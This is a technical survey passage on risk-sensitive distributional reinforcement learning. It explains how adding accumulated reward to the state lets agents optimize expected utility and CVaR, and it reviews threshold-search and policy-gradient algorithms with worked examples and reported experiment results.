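The experiments also do not show whether the learned policies achieve the best CVaR for the whole return. In three simulated robot tasks with random penalties, these policies scored 3,469, 886 and 1,526, close to the expert's 3,540, 892 and 1,478. But the expert was a distributional actor-critic agent trained with a CVaR objective. If its training used distorted action selection, as is usual for such agents, the learner could copy it closely while both fell short of that optimum. The scores are good evidence of imitation, the paper's main purpose, whether or not the expert's policy was optimal.

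General statements about the field can also mislead, because only some distributional algorithms optimize risk-sensitive objectives. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, write that safety-critical fields increasingly adopt distributional reinforcement learning "for its ability to optimize risk-sensitive objectives". An agent does not gain this ability just by learning return distributions and ranking its actions by CVaR. Two of the three had explained a year earlier, in *Beyond CVaR*, that applying a fixed risk measure at each step optimizes neither the whole-return objective nor the nested one.

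## Optimizing utility of return by adding past reward to the state

An agent that maximizes the expected utility of its undiscounted return needs to remember only the total reward collected so far, not its whole history. Once this total is part of the state, the best policy depends only on the current state, and the agent can find it by planning backwards.

The idea of adding past reward to the state is older than most of distributional reinforcement learning. Ávila Pires and colleagues credit Kreps with outlining it in 1977 for problems without discounting, and Bäuerle and Ott with using it in 2011 to maximize CVaR. In 2014 Bäuerle and Rieder applied a version of it to continuous, increasing utility functions.

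### Keeping a running total

An augmented state is a pair (x, c), where x is the ordinary state and c is the accumulated reward. Without discounting, a reward r changes c to

c′ = c + r.

With discounting, the agent also divides by γ:

c′ = (c + r) / γ.

The division converts past reward into the units of the current step. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 9 one step ago adds as much to the total return as a reward of 10 now, so the agent records it as 10. After two rewards of 10, c is about 23.5. If the return from then on is 50, the sum is 73.5, and multiplying by 0.9² gives 59.5. This is the discounted return from the start, 10 + 9 + 40.5. In general,

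c₀ + G₀ = γᵗ(c_t + G_t),

where c₀ is the starting value of c, normally zero, and G_t is the return from step t.

In the earlier square-root example, the agent first receives 0 or 100 with equal chance, then chooses between a sure 40 and a coin flip between 0 and 100. The choice now occurs in two different augmented states. Write U(x, c) for the highest expected square root of the total reward that the agent can achieve from (x, c). Working backwards,

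U(choice, 0) = max(6.32, 5) = 6.32

U(choice, 100) = max(11.83, 12.07) = 12.07

U(start, 0) = (6.32 + 12.07) / 2 = 9.20.

The agent takes the sure 40 after receiving 0 and the coin flip after receiving 100, and 9.20 is the best any policy can achieve. The procedure is the same as before, except that the agent applies the utility to c plus the later return. This comparison already includes past rewards, so the objective still needs the independence property but no longer needs the translation property.

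### Turning utility into ordinary reward

We can also turn the whole problem into one of maximizing a mean. At each step, replace the reward r with the change in utility that it causes:

u(c + r) − u(c).

Without discounting, the sum of these new rewards over T steps is

[u(c₁) − u(c₀)] + [u(c₂) − u(c₁)] + … + [u(c_T) − u(c_{T−1})] = u(c_T) − u(c₀).

The intermediate terms cancel, and u(c₀) is the same for every policy, so a policy that maximizes the expected sum of the new rewards also maximizes the expected utility of the return.

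In the example, the first step pays a new reward of 0 or 10. The mean new rewards for the second step are:

| Accumulated reward | Sure 40 | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | √40 − √0 = 6.32 | (0 + 10) / 2 = 5 |
| 100 | √140 − √100 = 1.83 | (0 + 4.14) / 2 = 2.07 |

The best total is 5 + (6.32 + 2.07) / 2 = 9.20, as before. If the agent took the square root of each reward separately, it would value the coin flip at 5 in both rows and never choose it.

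Any standard method for maximizing the mean return, such as Q-learning or DQN, can solve the new problem. Such a method stores one number for each augmented state and action, so an agent that remembers its past reward can maximize an expected utility without return distributions.

Researchers have used this construction for different purposes. Keramati and Gutkin used it in 2011 to model animals that act to keep their internal state near a set point, where the reward for eating is the resulting reduction in hunger. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) treats the probability that the total reward fails to exceed a threshold. The state includes the amount still needed to reach the threshold, and the only cost is 1 at the end if the total has not passed it, so the expected cost equals that probability.

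With discounting, the construction works for utilities that keep their shape when every return shrinks by the factor γ. More precisely, there must be a number α such that, for every c,

u(γc) = αu(c) + (1 − α)u(0).

The new reward is still u(c + r) − u(c), but the agent discounts it by α instead of γ. Exponential utility has no such α, but for square-root utility α is √γ, so an agent with γ = 0.9 should discount the new rewards by about 0.949 per step.

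### Maximizing CVaR by searching for a threshold

CVaR is not an expected utility, so adding past reward to the state is not enough to optimize it. Bäuerle and Ott solved this with a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev had published in 2000:

CVaR_α(G) = max over b of { b − E[max(b − G, 0)] / α }.

Here b is a threshold, and E[max(b − G, 0)] is the expected shortfall below it, counting returns above b as zero shortfall. The maximum occurs when b is the α-quantile of the return. For a fixed b, minimizing the expected shortfall is an expected-utility problem, which the agent can solve on augmented states. To maximize CVaR, it solves this problem for each b and picks the b with the highest value of the whole expression.

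In the earlier example with CVaR at 50%, the agent receives 1,000 half the time and otherwise chooses between a sure 10 and a coin flip between 0 and 100. The table shows the search:

| Threshold b | Best action at the choice | Expected shortfall from the start | b − shortfall / 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Sure 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | Either | 5 | 10 |
| 50 | Coin flip | 12.5 | 25 |
| 100 | Coin flip | 25 | 50 |
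| 1,000 | Coin flip | 475 | 50 |
| 1,100 | Coin flip | 575 | −50 |

The highest value is 50, which is the best possible CVaR, and the agent can reach it with b = 100. At the choice, the expected shortfall is 90 for the sure 10 and 50 for the coin flip, so the agent sticks with the coin flip.

When the agent chooses, its accumulated reward is zero regardless of the reward on the other branch, so its information about that branch comes from b. If the other branch gave a reward of 5 instead of 1,000, the best threshold would be between 5 and 10, and the agent would take the sure 10. Fixing b at the start is a form of precommitment.

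The program starts c at −b instead of zero, so the accumulated reward measures how far the agent is from its threshold, and the utility is min(c + G, 0) for every b. Planning on augmented states solves the problem for all values of c together, so the search only has to compare starting values. Agents with different CVaR levels can share the same policy because the distance to the threshold is what matters later. An earlier example showed that they cannot share a rule based on the state and an adjusted CVaR level.

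Errors in the expected shortfall matter more at low CVaR levels. Searching over thresholds that are δ apart lowers the CVaR by at most δ, but a policy whose expected shortfall is too high by ε can lower it by up to ε/α. At α = 5%, an error of 0.1 in the expected shortfall can lower the CVaR by 2. Ávila Pires and colleagues give a bound of 4ε when both tolerances are ε, but their proof leaves out the division by α. The correct bound is ε + ε/α, or 21ε at α = 5%.

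The threshold method also makes the agent indifferent between returns above b. With b = 100, an agent that had already secured a return of 100 would have no reason to collect more reward. This is consistent with maximizing CVaR, which depends only on the worst outcomes, but a designer would probably want the agent to break such ties by choosing the action with the highest mean return.

The method needs more care when the agent seeks risk. The average over the best fraction α of outcomes is

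min over b of { b + E[max(G − b, 0)] / α },

so the best policy maximizes an expression that b minimizes. Consider a choice between a sure 6 and a 30% chance of 10, with α = 50%. Each option scores 6, but an agent that picks the sure 6 with probability 2/7 and the gamble otherwise scores 7.71. The threshold search correctly finds this value at b = 4.29, where the two options tie. An agent that breaks the tie by always choosing the same option still scores only 6. Ávila Pires and colleagues present the risk-seeking case as analogous to ordinary CVaR, but there the agent may have to randomize with the right probabilities.

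### Distributional dynamic programming

Ávila Pires and colleagues combined augmented states with return distributions in a general planning method they call distributional dynamic programming. The objective can be any function K that assigns a score to the distribution of c + G. The method has two versions, both adapted from classical planning.

Value iteration starts with a guessed return distribution for every augmented state. In each round, it goes through the actions available in each augmented state. For each action, it builds the distribution of R + γG′ from the guesses at the next augmented states, adds c and computes the score. It keeps the return distribution of the best-scoring action as the new guess. Policy iteration starts with a complete policy and computes its return distributions. It then changes the policy to take the best-scoring action in each augmented state, and repeats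 both steps.

The guarantees depend on three conditions:

- Indifference to mixtures: this is the independence property, applied to augmented states.
- Indifference to the discount: if one distribution scores at least as well as another, it still does after γ multiplies all the returns.
- Lipschitz continuity: the score changes by at most a constant L times the Wasserstein distance between two distributions.

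In a task with a fixed number of steps, the first two conditions are enough, and both methods find an optimal policy after as many rounds as there are steps. Without discounting, indifference to mixtures is enough by itself. These conditions are also necessary, because if indifference to either mixtures or the discount is missing, greedy choices can fail even with optimal return distributions.

For discounted tasks that never end, the proof also uses Lipschitz continuity, with constant L. After n rounds, the best score in the program's guesses differs from the optimum by at most Lγⁿ times the largest initial error. If rewards lie between 0 and 10, γ is 0.9, L is 1 and every initial guess is a return of 0, 44 rounds are enough to bring the score within 1 of the optimum. The bound for the policy that acts greedily on these guesses is looser and guarantees the same accuracy after 51 rounds.

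Every expected utility is indifferent to mixtures. The table shows which common ones meet the other two conditions, with x standing for accumulated reward plus later return:

| Utility of x | Purpose | Indifferent to the discount | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | Mean return | Yes | Yes |
| min(x, 0) | Shortfall below a threshold, CVaR | Yes | Yes |
| −\|x\| | Hitting a target | Yes | Yes |
| −x² | Hitting a target, with large misses counting more | Yes | No |
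| 1 if x > 0, otherwise 0 | Probability of beating a target | Yes | No |
| √x | Risk aversion that declines with wealth | Yes | No |
| −exp(−kx) | Constant risk aversion | No | No |

Without discounting, the agent can optimize all seven in tasks with a fixed number of steps. For discounted tasks that never end, the guarantee covers far fewer utilities. With a single kind of reward, a utility that meets both conditions at every discount factor must have one constant slope for positive x and another for negative x. This form includes CVaR and hitting a target, but no smoothly curved utility.

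The guarantee does not cover the square root, which is not Lipschitz because its slope is infinite at zero. Ordinary planning theory still applies if rewards are bounded and never negative, because the new rewards √(c + r) − √c are then also bounded and the agent discounts them by √γ, which is less than 1.

Value iteration and policy iteration can both fail when the objective is the probability of beating a target, as in the earlier example of endless waiting. Value iteration can start from the optimal return distributions and still produce the policy that never stops, while every round predicts a positive return with certainty. Policy iteration can alternate between the optimal policy and the policy that never stops.

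Ávila Pires and colleagues found a milder problem with −x², where the estimated scores converge at each value of c but not uniformly over all values. They could not turn this into an example where planning fails, so they leave open whether Lipschitz continuity is necessary. They also don't know whether an optimal return distribution always exists under the three conditions.

### Adding the time step

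Moghimi and colleagues showed that an agent does not need indifference to the discount in tasks with a fixed number of steps if its state also includes the time step. The agent can then multiply c + G by the discount for that step before applying the utility, which recovers the return as seen from the start. This allows exponential utility with discounting, as well as discount factors that vary over time. Bäuerle and Rieder similarly include the current discount in the state, along with the discounted reward so far.

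Moghimi and colleagues also extended the threshold search to a wider class of risk measures, optimized certainty equivalents, which have the form

max over c₀ of { −c₀ + E[f(c₀ + G)] }.

CVaR is the case f(x) = min(x, 0)/α. With f(x) = x − kx², the formula gives the mean minus k times the variance, and the best c₀ is minus the mean return. In the earlier example, k = 0.01 and the agent has a 50% chance of receiving 1,000 instead of choosing between a sure 40 and a coin flip between 0 and 100. Judged by the mean minus k times the variance, the coin flip was better than the sure 40 from the start but worse once the agent reached the choice. If the agent starts with c₀ = −525 and maximizes the expected value of f, the coin flip is better at both times.

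For tasks without a fixed end, Moghimi and colleagues use a cutoff like the one for exponential utility. After a chosen number of steps, an agent with a smooth utility switches to maximizing the mean, and they bound the resulting loss.

### Do return distributions still add anything?

Constructing new rewards raises the question of whether distributional planning can do anything that classical planning on augmented states cannot. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that if the rewards must work in every task with the same augmented states, no rewards can represent an objective that is not an expected utility or that depends on the discount.

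For discounted tasks that never end, they also prove that any objective that is indifferent to mixtures and Lipschitz continuous is an expected utility. Classical planning with redefined rewards can therefore already handle the objectives their guarantee covers. Whether distributional planning can optimize any other objectives in such tasks is an open question.

In tasks with a fixed number of steps, distributional planning can handle some objectives that are not expected utilities. One example is an objective that scores 1 if the return is certain not to be negative and 0 otherwise. It prefers a sure return of 1 to a coin flip between 1 and −1. If each option is mixed with some chance of a −1 return, both score 0 and the preference disappears. Mixing can remove a preference in this way but never reverse it, so the objective satisfies indifference to mixtures. Expected utility would require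 the preference to remain after mixing.

The practical gain from this example is small. An agent can also solve it by maximizing its worst possible return, which requires only one number per state and no accumulated reward. The proof rules out solving the problem by designing new rewards for a mean-maximizing agent, but it does not rule out other classical methods. The paper also mentions tasks in which the original rewards have a finite mean but the new ones do not, and calls these tasks arguably pathological.

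Distributional planning has no advantage for CVaR either. CVaR violates indifference to mixtures even on augmented states, so distributional planning also has to search for a threshold. An ordinary value function for the expected shortfall is enough for this search.

Neither method can optimize some objectives, such as making the agent's return distribution as close as possible, in Wasserstein distance, to one with equal chances of 0 and 1. A certain return of 0 and a certain return of 1 are equally far from this target, but an even mixture of them matches it exactly. For such problems, *Markov Decision Processes of the Third Kind* (2026) uses gradient descent to adjust the policy directly until the distribution of accumulated reward approaches the target.

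Distributions remain useful when the objective may change, because an agent can use them to score existing policies under a new utility, which a value function learned for one utility would not allow. The agent can also combine these policies by following whichever scores best in its current augmented state. Under the three conditions, the combined policy is at least as good as each original policy.

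### An agent that aims for a chosen return

Ávila Pires and colleagues tested their approach with DηN, a version of QR-DQN that also receives the accumulated reward, c, as an input. For each action, the network outputs quantiles of the later return. The agent adds c to each quantile, applies the utility and averages the results to score the action. It uses these scores both to act and to choose the next action in its training targets.

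The first experiments used a 4 × 4 grid with γ = 0.997. One corner gave a reward of 2 per visit and another gave −1. With the utility −|x|, starting c at −5 makes a return of 5 optimal. Each trained agent was tested on eight targets between −8 and 7, and the average error over 30 training runs was at most 0.15 for every target. In a second grid, with γ = 1/2 and only positive rewards, the agent hit small targets such as 0.25 by choosing when to collect a reward.

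In a test of CVaR, the agent chose between a safe exit worth 1 and an exit worth 3 behind cells that gave a reward of −2 half the time. Without retraining, it took the safe exit at low CVaR levels and the risky one more often as the level rose. In some episodes, however, it collected nothing, which is a poor result at any level. Errors in its estimates probably made every action seem certain to reach the threshold, so it chose at random. Meanwhile, dividing by γ at every step increased the amount it still had to collect, until future rewards could no longer cover it.

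Results from another grid showed how sensitive such agents are to estimation errors. The agent had to finish quickly while keeping a separate reward above a limit, with a penalty for falling below it. Raising the penalty weight from 50 to 500 should hardly have changed the best policy. But when the limit allowed a three-step route, the average episode grew from 3.4 to 6.0 steps, because the larger weight magnified small errors in the estimated shortfall and made the agent too cautious.

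In the Atari game Pong, the agent had to reach a chosen score difference, which sometimes meant letting the opponent score. The table shows discounted returns averaged over 12 training runs:

| Target return | Average return | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 0 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| −1 | −1.03 | 0.19 |
| −2 | −2.06 | 0.18 |
| −4 | −3.97 | 0.14 |

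The agent came close to every target except 4. Ávila Pires and colleagues suspect it had too little training data with returns that high, though 4 may also have been unattainable in the short games they used.

The Pong experiment omitted the usual random repetition of actions to make returns deterministic, so it tested control over the return rather than caution. The experiments tested CVaR only on small grids. None compared DηN with an ordinary DQN trained on the new rewards, so they do not show whether learning distributions helped.

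### The cost of a larger state

Adding the accumulated reward to the state can greatly increase the number of states. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) uses an augmented state in which each step has a cost between 0 and 1, so the total after t steps can be anywhere from 0 to t. If costs come in hundredths, each ordinary state can have 10,001 totals after 100 steps. The review *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) notes that planning with augmented states typically takes more computation. The added computation is smaller when rewards are rare, because c then takes few values.

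A neural network can accept c as a continuous input, but it needs training on many values of c in each state. DηN therefore starts each training episode with a random value of c. This was not enough in Pong, where its designers could not reproduce their results without also editing the recorded data. The accumulated reward does not affect what happens in the game, so a program can replace c in a recorded step with any other value, recalculate c′ and use the result as a valid new example.

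Discounting causes problems in long tasks. With γ = 0.99, the initial value of c grows by a factor of about 23,000 over 1,000 steps. Later actions also have little effect on the return measured from the start. In Pong, with γ = 0.997 and 15 decisions per second, a point scored after 25 seconds adds 0.32 to that return, and one scored after a minute adds 0.07. Ávila Pires and colleagues therefore cut the games from 30 minutes to 25 seconds.

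For each task, the designer also has to choose a range of thresholds to search when optimizing CVaR. The search relies on estimated returns, so it can pick a poor threshold even if the agent then acts well. In the grid designed for risk seeking, an almost risk-neutral setting gave an average return of 2.6, when about 2.99 was possible. Ávila Pires and colleagues attribute the gap to errors in choosing the threshold.

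More recent results suggest that these drawbacks are manageable in larger tasks. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) trained simulated robots to collect reward while limiting a separate cost, such as contact with hazards. The usual method limits only the average cost, so an agent can offset high-cost episodes with low-cost ones. Their agent, UCP, tracks its accumulated cost and is penalized for the expected cost above a budget. The budget sets the starting value of the accumulated cost, so the user can change the budget without retraining.

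On the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, UCP matched or outperformed the other methods in all six speed-limit tasks and did better by a large margin in all 16 navigation tasks. In one navigation task, a version that limited only the average cost stayed just within its budget on average but often exceeded it, sometimes by more than a factor of two. The full version had almost no expected cost above the budget and collected only slightly less reward. Both versions learn return distributions, so the difference comes from the objective.

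## Learning algorithms that target the risk of the whole return

An agent that knows its environment can maximize the CVaR of its whole return by planning on augmented states and trying every starting threshold, but an agent that learns from experience has to find a good threshold while its policy and estimates are still changing.

### One distribution per action and a running threshold

Lim and Malik proposed a small change to QR-DQN. Their agent still learns one return distribution for each state and action, but it ranks actions by CVaR only at the start:

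1. In the first state, take the action with the highest CVaR at level α, and set a threshold s to the α-quantile of that action's return.
2. After each reward r, replace s with (s − r)/γ.
3. In each later state, take the action whose return has the smallest expected shortfall below s.

During training, the program stores the threshold with each recorded step and applies the same rule to choose the next action in the target.

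In the earlier task, the first reward is 0 or 100 with equal chance, and the agent then chooses between a sure 40 and a coin flip between 0 and 100. With CVaR at 75%, the best plan is to flip the coin after 0 and take the sure 40 after 100, for a CVaR of 80. The best plan that ignores the first reward always takes the sure 40 and has a CVaR of 73.3. Under the best plan, the 75% quantile of the return is 140. After a reward of 0, the agent cannot reach 140, so it picks the option with the higher mean. After a reward of 100, it needs 40 more to reach 140, which the sure option guarantees.

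The agent chooses correctly here although its distributions do not depend on the threshold. If a waiting step separated the first reward from the choice, however, the waiting state would have a single learned distribution that mixes the returns of both later choices. The agent would then predict a CVaR of 70 for a plan whose actual CVaR is 80, and would wrongly prefer a sure 75 offered at the start. An agent whose distributions also depend on the accumulated reward would avoid this error.

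Lim and Malik's guarantee therefore covers a special case, in which exactly one policy has the best CVaR and that policy is Markov, with the same rule at every step. If the agent already has that policy's true return distributions, the three steps reproduce the policy. With suitable thresholds, and a further condition to cover actions the policy does not take, a training update also leaves those distributions unchanged. It is an open question whether updates from other starting estimates reach those distributions, though they did in simple tasks with known solutions.

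In practice the agent sets its thresholds from its own estimates, which can keep it on a bad plan. In another of the earlier tasks, the agent receives 1,000 half the time and otherwise chooses between a sure 10 and a coin flip between 0 and 100. With CVaR at 40%, always flipping the coin is the unique best policy and scores 37.5. But if the agent currently expects to take the sure 10, the 40% quantile of its return is 10. With a threshold of 10, the sure option has no shortfall and the coin flip has an expected shortfall of 5, so the agent takes the sure 10 and its estimates don't change. It would flip the coin only if the threshold were above 20, so a search over all starting thresholds would find the better plan.

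### Lim and Malik's experiments

Their simplest test was the earlier task with three successive choices, where the best fixed policy switches from all safe to all risky at a CVaR level of about 65%. The new method beat distorted action selection at every level tested. Distorted action selection already plays safe throughout at the levels where that is the best fixed policy, so the new method's advantage there must come from reacting to past rewards or from estimation error.

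In the second test, the agent held a put option, the right to sell a stock at a fixed price, and decided each day for up to 100 days whether to exercise it. Lim and Malik fitted a standard price model to each of ten large Dow Jones stocks using data from 2005 to 2015, and trained on simulated prices. Their method had a better CVaR than distorted action selection, especially at low levels, on both simulated prices and real prices from 2016 to 2019. The task suits the guarantee because the only reward comes at the end, so the threshold depends only on the time step, which the state already includes. The evidence from real prices is limited because there were ten test episodes per stock, so CVaR at 20% depends on just two of them.

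On the Atari game Asterix, where distorted action selection did worse than a risk-neutral agent, the new method had the most concentrated returns and the best CVaR at 25% overall. This result comes from three training runs and mostly reflects the early game, because at γ = 0.99 a point scored after 460 decisions adds only 1% of its value to the measured return.

Lim and Malik also caution that training reuses old recorded steps, whose thresholds may no longer suit the current policy.

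### Remembering the path taken

Zhou and colleagues designed trajectory Q-learning to work with any distorted expectation. Given the states and actions so far, the agent learns the distribution of its total return, counted from the start of the trajectory, and chooses the action whose distribution has the highest distorted expectation. A recurrent network summarizes the history, and a second network learns ordinary return distributions for use in the training targets.

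Evaluation of a fixed policy provably converges, and choosing actions greedily never makes the policy worse. In a finite task, repeating these two steps leads to a policy that the method cannot improve. The convergence proof does not extend to value iteration, which updates the estimates without fully evaluating each policy. For value iteration, the analysis shows only that an update does not increase the error, so the estimates may never reach the optimum.

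The proofs assume that the next state is certain, that only rewards are random, and that the history leaves out the rewards received. Under these assumptions, a deterministic policy is just a fixed sequence of actions, and the method searches for the best sequence. In the task where the first reward is 0 or 100, the method could reach 73.3 but not 80.

Adding past rewards to the history would not help with CVaR. A known past reward shifts the CVaR of every option equally, so the method would again become distorted action selection. Random transitions cause a similar problem. In the task with the 1,000, the agent can tell from the history that it has missed the large payment, so it compares the remaining options by CVaR and takes the sure 10. The method therefore finds the best policy only among those that ignore realized rewards, and only where transitions are deterministic.

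Zhou and colleagues tested trajectory Q-learning on a small grid. Each move gave a reward of −2, some cells gave a certain reward of 20, and others gave 100 with probability 0.75. IQN with distorted action selection settled on the certain rewards, Lim and Malik's method found a slightly better route, and trajectory Q-learning found the best one. All these routes had three moves right and three down, and only 20 such routes exist.

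Zhou and colleagues also added random penalties to Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill. Using full force always incurred a penalty, while using no force incurred twice that penalty a quarter of the time. With large penalties, trajectory Q-learning clearly beat a memoryless agent that used distorted action selection, and with small ones the difference shrank. To limit computation, the network received only the last ten steps as input. They acknowledge that these are toy tasks.

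### Mixtures of CVaRs

A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. Spectral risk measures include the risk-averse distorted expectations, such as the "worse of two draws" measure. For example, the earlier plan, which returns 100 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise, has a value of 0.5 × 89 + 0.5 × 45 = 67 under an equal mix of the mean and CVaR at 20%. An agent that maximizes this mix prefers the plan to a sure 50, unlike one that maximizes CVaR at 20% alone.

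Each CVaR in the mix has its own threshold, and together the thresholds define a concave utility made of straight pieces. For the equal mix, the slope is 3 below the 20% quantile of the return and 0.5 above it. This utility always increases with the return, whereas the utility for CVaR alone is flat above its threshold.

Moghimi and Ku built QR-SRM, which alternates between two tasks. With the utility fixed, it learns return distributions and a policy on states that include the accumulated reward and the current discount. It then updates the utility with new thresholds taken from the return distribution at the start. Using the learned distribution avoids a search over thresholds, which would have up to 8,000 combinations for three thresholds with 20 possible values each.

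Moghimi and Ku prove that the policy approaches the best one when the utility is fixed, but for the whole alternation they prove only that the score never falls. The alternation can stop too early. In the task with the 1,000, if QR-SRM with CVaR at 40% started from the plan to take the sure 10, it would compute a threshold of 10 and keep that plan.

The learned distributions also show how the agent's caution changes over time. An agent that starts with CVaR at level α should later act as if its level were the probability, from its current state, of ending at or below the original α-quantile (with a correction for ties). In the same task with CVaR at 50%, that quantile is 100. At the choice, a coin flip is certain to leave the total at or below 100, so the adjusted level is 100%, as mentioned earlier. On the branch with the reward of 1,000, the level falls to zero. The average of these levels,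 weighted by the probability of each branch, is the original 50%. Moghimi and Ku use this calculation only to explain a policy that has already been found.

They compared several agents on simulated trading, where the price tends to return to an average, and on Lunar Lander, a spacecraft simulation, with added wind:

| Agent and training objective | Trading: mean | Trading: CVaR at 20% | Lander: mean | Lander: CVaR at 20% |
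|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN, mean | 1.40 | −1.76 | 32.7 | −24.8 |
| Distorted action selection, CVaR at 20% | 0.40 | −0.17 | 18.5 | −18.8 |
| Augmented states with one threshold, CVaR at 20% | 0.64 | −0.27 | 11.9 | −19.1 |
| QR-SRM, CVaR at 20% | 0.56 | −0.21 | 22.3 | −13.5 |
| QR-SRM, equal mix of mean and CVaR at 20% | 1.11 | −0.68 | 31.7 | −2.9 |

Distorted action selection had the best CVaR at 20% in trading, although it does not optimize that objective. When the objective was CVaR at 50%, it scored 0.14, about half the scores of the two agents that tracked past rewards (0.27 and 0.28). Its relative performance therefore depends heavily on the chosen CVaR level.

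In Lunar Lander, the equal mix gave a better CVaR at 20% than training directly for CVaR at 20%. Even QR-SRM trained for the mean reached −8.1. Moghimi and Ku suggest that an agent trained only on its worst outcomes learns too little from its successes. Standard deviations across training runs ranged from 4 to 32 points for this measure, so the ranking is uncertain.

QR-SRM handles only tasks with a limited set of actions. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) extends the approach to actor-critic agents, including ones that learn from recorded data.

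### What the discount does to risk

Discounting shrinks later gains and losses, so it changes how cautious an agent should be about them. Moghimi and colleagues studied discounts that need not shrink by the same factor at every step. With the hyperbolic discount 1/(1 + t), one more step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 1/2 at step 0 and by 10/11 at step 9. An agent that discounts this way may take $1 today over $1.10 tomorrow, yet plan to wait the extra day when the same choice is a year away.

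In one of their examples, an agent on a grid can walk to one of six targets, listed here from nearest to farthest. Two amounts mean equal chances of each: 40 or 0; 70 or 0; 40 or 10; a sure 20; 70 or 20; 40 or 30. The best target depends on both the discount and the attitude to risk:

| Objective | Discount 0.8ᵗ | Discount 1/(1 + t) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2nd | 1st |
| Exponential utility, k = 0.5 | 3rd | 5th |
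| Exponential utility, k = 1.5 | 4th | 6th |

Hyperbolic discounting penalizes the first few steps more and later steps less, so the risk-neutral agent goes to the nearest gamble. The cautious agents avoid the two near targets that may give no reward, and they lose less by walking farther. Changing the discount may therefore change how much risk an agent takes, and whether it takes more or less depends on its objective.

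With a smooth utility, the agent can eventually switch to maximizing the mean at little cost. Under exponential utility, Moghimi and colleagues prove that a switch after T steps costs at most

k(ΔR)²D² / 8,

where ΔR is the range of rewards and D is the sum of all discount weights from step T on. With k = 0.01, rewards between 0 and 10 and γ = 0.9, the limit for a switch after 12 steps is about 1 unit of certainty equivalent.

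An agent that optimizes CVaR, by contrast, is cautious mostly in its early decisions. With the same rewards and discount, later returns lie between 0 and 100. If the agent's return, discounted to the start, is still 1 unit short of its threshold after 44 steps, it would need a later return of 103 to close the gap. It cannot reach the threshold, so it maximizes the mean. If it has already passed the threshold, it is indifferent to everything that follows.

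Moghimi and colleagues compared their hyperbolic agent on 50 Atari games with one that restarted the same discount at every step. Keeping the discount fixed from the start gave better scores in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18%. This supports planning with a consistent discount, but the comparison did not test caution.

### Learning from whole episodes

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly and need no return distribution at each state. In the version that Tamar and colleagues introduced for CVaR in 2015, the program plays N episodes, estimates the α-quantile q of their returns, and changes the policy's parameters in the direction

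(1/αN) × sum over episodes with G ≤ q of (G − q) × (gradient of the log-probability of the episode's actions).

The factor G − q is negative, so the update makes the actions in the worst episodes less likely. The update uses the whole return from the start, which avoids the mismatch that affects distorted action selection. But the policy still needs the accumulated reward as an input if the best choice depends on it, and many of these methods search only Markov policies.

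The drawback is that the method needs many episodes. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, point out that at α = 5% it discards 95% of its episodes, so a batch of 1,000 leaves 50 to learn from. An early success is usually among the discarded episodes, a problem Greenberg and colleagues (2022) named "blindness to success". Learning can also stop completely. If 30% of episodes return 0 and none returns less, every episode in the worst 20% has G = q, so the update is zero.

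Gradient methods can also converge to the wrong plan. In the task with the 1,000 and CVaR at 40%, suppose the policy flips the coin with probability p. As p rises from 0 to 0.4, the CVaR falls from 10 to 7.5, then rises to 37.5 at p = 1. A policy that starts with p below 0.4 will therefore learn to take the sure 10.

Mead and colleagues keep every episode but cap its return G at C, and maximize the mean of min(G, C). They prove that this also maximizes CVaR if C is the α-quantile of the best policy's return. Each step's reward becomes the increase in the capped running total, the same construction that turns an expected utility into ordinary rewards. Since the best policy's quantile is unknown, they move C gradually toward the current policy's α-quantile and never let it fall below a chosen minimum.

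Mead and colleagues compared return capping with the original gradient method and with a version based on PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. In one maze, the short route passed a guard who might impose a large penalty, and the objective was CVaR at 5%. Return capping found the safe route in all six training runs. The PPO version found it in two, took the short route in one and failed to reach the goal in three. The original method never reached the goal. In a driving task, the PPO version learned about as fast as return capping, but only when they excluded two of its eight runs, which had failed.

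Performance depended heavily on the minimum cap. In the mazes, the theoretically correct value worked worse than a lower one because the agent settled on the short route before it had discovered the long one. In the Lunar Lander task, setting a good minimum required first training a risk-neutral agent for 400,000 steps.

*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) uses the discarded data in another way. CVaR is the average of the quantiles below α, and an agent that may choose a different action for each quantile level can learn the best achievable quantile at each level step by step. In Marthe's earlier example, the agent receives 1 with probability 2/3 and otherwise chooses between a sure 0.5 and a coin flip between 0 and 1. When it has to choose, the best achievable quantile is 0.5 for levels below 50%, from the sure option, and 1 for levels above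 50%, from the coin flip. Mixing these values with the other branch gives 1 with probability 5/6, so the best 25% quantile at the start is 1. The agent flips the coin to achieve this quantile, because it needs a 1 from the choice.

Luo and Delage add gradients from such quantile estimates to the ordinary CVaR gradient. With Markov policies, their method needed fewer samples to learn than the ordinary gradient did, and it consistently outperformed the other methods they tested.

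Few comparisons include both policy gradients and distributional methods. Lim and Malik did not include policy gradients in their experiments, and Moghimi and Ku compared only distributional agents. Mead and colleagues tested only policy gradients but cite a 2024 study by Luo and colleagues in which Lim and Malik's method performed poorly compared with policy gradients.

### CVaR without return distributions

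*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) maximizes the CVaR of the whole return with ordinary value estimates on augmented states. In Bäuerle and Ott's original formulation, the only reward is the final shortfall, which never arrives if a discounted task has no end. A value of zero everywhere then satisfies the Bellman equation. If a program starts from bounded estimates, as most do, its estimates converge to zero and give it no basis for choosing between actions.

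Muni and colleagues instead reward each step by how much it reduces the shortfall:

min(z + r, 0) − min(z, 0),

where z is the accumulated reward minus the threshold. This is again the change-in-utility construction, and the correct values are now the only bounded solution. The agent needs to consider only values of z between −r_max/(1 − γ) and r_max/(1 − γ), where r_max is the largest possible size of a reward. With r_max = 1, γ = 0.9 and a spacing of 0.1, that makes 201 values of z for each ordinary state.

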